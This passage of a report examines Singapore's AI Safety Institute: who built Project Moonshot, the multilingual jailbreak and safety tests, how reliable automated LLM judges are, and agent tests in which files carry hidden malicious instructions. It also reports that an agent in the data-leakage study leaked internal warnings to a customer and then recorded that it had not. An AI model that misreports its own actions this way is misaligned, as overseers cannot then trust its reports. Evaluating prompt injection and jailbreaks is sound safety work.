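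The DTC meets the last criterion, the absence of regulatory powers, but its partner IMDA is a regulator. CFG warned that the European AI Office might find it hard to win the trust of AI companies while also enforcing the law against them. IMDA has had little of this difficulty so far because Singapore has no general AI law to enforce. If the government acts on Teo's comparison with aviation by making binding rules, and has IMDA enforce them, companies may become more cautious about what they share with the institute.

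## What the institute has produced under this arrangement

### Project Moonshot and the question of credit

Project Moonshot is a free toolkit that companies can use to test applications built on large language models. It combines benchmarking and red teaming. According to IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024), Teo launched it on 31 May 2024.

Accounts differ on who made the Moonshot toolkit. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* names the AI Verify Foundation as the developer, and the foundation presents the toolkit as its own. Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* credits the foundation and IMDA, with help from the AI company DataRobot and the investment firm Temasek. CSIS credits Singapore's safety institute and lists Moonshot beside Inspect, the British institute's toolkit. The Singapore institute calls Moonshot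 "our open source evaluation tool" on its *About Us* page.

CSIS had some basis for this, because the foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, which runs the institute with the DTC. But none of these accounts credits the DTC with building the toolkit, and most of the work came before the designation. Moonshot is therefore poor evidence of what the designation achieved. AI Verify is too, because it dates from 2022, though the institute also lists it among "our testing tools".

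The table shows which Singaporean body did the work for each main output.

| Output | Who did the work in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Project Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation and IMDA |
| Red teaming challenges, 2024 and 2026 | IMDA |
| Pilot scheme for commercial AI testers, 2025 | AI Verify Foundation and IMDA |
| International network's tests of multilingual safety and of agents | Singapore AISI, including IMDA staff; the DTC's share is unknown |
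| Test of automated judges with Canada | IMDA, with one of the four authors |
| Test of data leakage with South Korea | Singapore AISI; the DTC's share is unknown |
| Research grants and most academic papers | DTC and the researchers it funds |
| International and company agreements | IMDA or its parent ministry |

The DTC's share of the work on the network's joint tests is unknown because the reports list contributors without their employers. At least one contributor, Wan Sie Lee, works at IMDA. Another, Akriti Vij, is listed under IMDA in a May 2026 paper and under the Singapore AISI in a June 2026 paper, so the testers may treat the two names as interchangeable.

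The red teaming challenges are a clearer case. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had more than 350 participants from nine countries look for biased stereotypes in four language models, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The later challenge, on data leakage, had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) names IMDA as the organiser of the series. On its website, the institute nevertheless counts such challenges as its own work. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* credits the foundation and IMDA with the pilot scheme, which paired testing firms with companies that use generative AI.

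### The multilingual test

The institute's fullest published work is a multilingual safety test conducted with other members of the international network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) published a summary at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, naming Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* mentions only Japan as Singapore's partner on the report. The full report followed in June 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a version of that report, names the Singapore AISI as the sole leader. Singapore did the central work, running the tests in all ten languages, writing the instructions for the human reviewers and analysing the results.

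The test worked as follows:

1. The testers took 699 English prompts from three public collections. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and 148 concerned privacy. Violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 each.
2. They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, and Telugu, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 new prompts.
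3. The Singapore AISI used Moonshot to put the prompts to two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
4. A third language model acted as a judge. It marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and noted whether the model had refused the request.
5. Reviewers from the participating institutes marked the responses in their own languages. When they disagreed with the judge, their verdict counted.

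On average, the reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not reveal which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but their scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable response only about half the time. They did best on intellectual property. On privacy, they unexpectedly did worse in English than in other languages, by up to 14 points for one model.

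The judge was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in three other languages. Its most common error was accepting responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human reviewer thought it helped the user violate the man's privacy.

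These error rates are as large as the differences the test was meant to find, so if a tester relied on the judge alone, a 10-point gap between English and Japanese could come from either the model or the judge. Human review reduces this problem but does not remove it, since different people reviewed each language and most languages had few reviewers. Vij and colleagues still found that over 80% of the differences in verdict between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote.

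The test's results also come from a single run per language, although trial runs in English and Japanese were fairly consistent. The translations kept details that made little sense elsewhere. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test piracy in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Cantonese was tested with only some of the prompts, none of them jailbreaks.

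The test has had some influence outside government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, cites the test in its 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, as evidence that safety training can weaken in other languages. However, the brief concerns weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks, which were not among the test's five categories.

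### Can one model judge another?

Testers use automated judges because people cannot read every response in every language. Canada's National Research Council studied these judges further on behalf of the Canadian institute. Its paper, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), has one author from IMDA and compares six judges, including models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

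The researchers started with 356 queries. In 300 of these, users wanted advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and the other 56 concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. One model answered them all, and the researchers translated the queries and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Each judge then answered six yes-or-no questions about every response, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave enough warnings.

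Simple agreement between judges can mislead. If nearly every judge calls nearly everything safe, they will agree most of the time even if they choose their few "unsafe" verdicts at random. The researchers therefore also used a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judges agreed 92% of the time on the safety of English responses about violence and crime, with an alpha of 0.60. They agreed 74% of the time on the advice queries, but alpha was −0.04. This implies that they would have disagreed in about 25% of cases by chance alone, compared with the 26% in which they did disagree.

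Some of this disagreement was about principle. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice responses as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Someone has to decide what counts as safe first, because adding more judges cannot settle that question.

The study had no human verdicts to compare with, so it measures whether judges are consistent, not whether they are right. The published agreement figures for advice in French and Farsi are identical on all six questions, which looks like a copying mistake but does not affect the English results.

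### Tests of AI agents

The network's next exercise, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), moved from testing conversations to testing agents. The British institute led the part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's part gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Other tasks were ordinary requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

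The agents passed fewer than half of the tasks on average, 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller. Seah and colleagues took this as a tentative sign that models are less safe as agents than in conversation. But an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't operate its tools, so the pass rate reflects both competence and safety. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks broke down in execution. The two automated judges also did worse than in the multilingual test, disagreeing with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language.

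The institute's later test with South Korea dealt with both problems more carefully. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) scored correctness and safety separately, and replaced broad verdicts with 5 to 15 narrow criteria per task, such as whether any email disclosed a password-like access key. The tasks were routine office work, with no attacker involved. In one, the agent had to send a meeting summary to everyone who had attended, including people from another company. The notes also recorded that the agent's own side was thinking of suing that company.

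There were 12 such tasks, six from each country. Each institute built its own test environment and ran three models ten times on every task, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model simulated the user and judged the results.

The agents met most individual criteria but often missed at least one. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 17% to 58% of runs in Singapore's environment were fully correct and fully safe, compared with 15% to 35% in South Korea's. The delivery task shows why it is useful to score correctness and safety separately. In this task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's confidential details. In Singapore's environment, two of the three models met every correctness criterion for the task but never completed a fully safe run.

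Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One recognised that it must not tell a customer about internal warnings on the customer's file, then disclosed them and recorded that it had not. A tester who read only the agent's own report would have missed the leak.

Running everything twice also showed how much results can depend on the test environment. On Singapore's six tasks, the safest model was fully safe in 100% of runs in Singapore's environment and 98% in South Korea's, but fully correct in 58% of runs in one environment and 35% in the other. For this model at least, the safety results were much more consistent than the correctness results. People checked only a tenth of the runs, so the other scores depend on the judge.

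### Agreements on testing

Singapore's government has signed agreements with other governments and with companies, some of which involve the institute more clearly than others. The memorandum that Teo signed with Britain in November 2024 covers both countries' institutes as well as IMDA. Singapore also reached an agreement on AI safety with the European Union's AI Office that month. Britain and the EU both take part in the network's joint tests, which gave cooperation on evaluation a practical basis. But neither could promise Singapore access to a private company's unreleased models.

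IMDA signed its memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) connected it with worries about Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. The agreement gives the institute a named role in work on the planned framework for access to frontier models.

The agreement with Anthropic followed on 14 October 2026. *美國 Anthropic 進駐新加坡 簽署 AI 合作備忘錄* (方, 2026) reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of the company, and Chng Kai Fong, the permanent secretary of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, signed it. It covers safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* describes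 technical exchanges on testing standards with the country's "AI safety, security and assurance institutions". This phrase most likely includes the Singapore AISI, but could also cover the Cyber Security Agency and the AI Verify Foundation.

The commitments are modest so far. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had not said how much money or how many staff it would commit. *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) reports that the company had no plans yet for a research operation there, but was working to make its models available "on soil", which presumably means running them in local data centres. That would help customers who must keep data in the country, but it would not give evaluators earlier access to models.

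### Access to models before release

No public evidence shows that the institute has tested a model before its release. The multilingual test used models that anyone could download. The models used as judges in the Canadian study were all available through a commercial service, and the test with South Korea accessed its three models through ordinary online interfaces. Public models suited these tests because the testers mainly wanted to improve their methods, and other researchers can repeat such work more easily. However, the institute's published results could not have influenced a decision to release any of these models.

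In 2024 the American institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on testing, and OpenAI's chief executive said his company was arranging to give the institute early access to its next model. Singapore has no comparable public commitment, and Koh reported that the October agreement did not give it priority access.

A safety institute might keep early access to models confidential, so the lack of published results does not by itself show that the institute has no such access. But the ministry's reply to parliament about Mythos, which the government could not test, also suggests that it has none.
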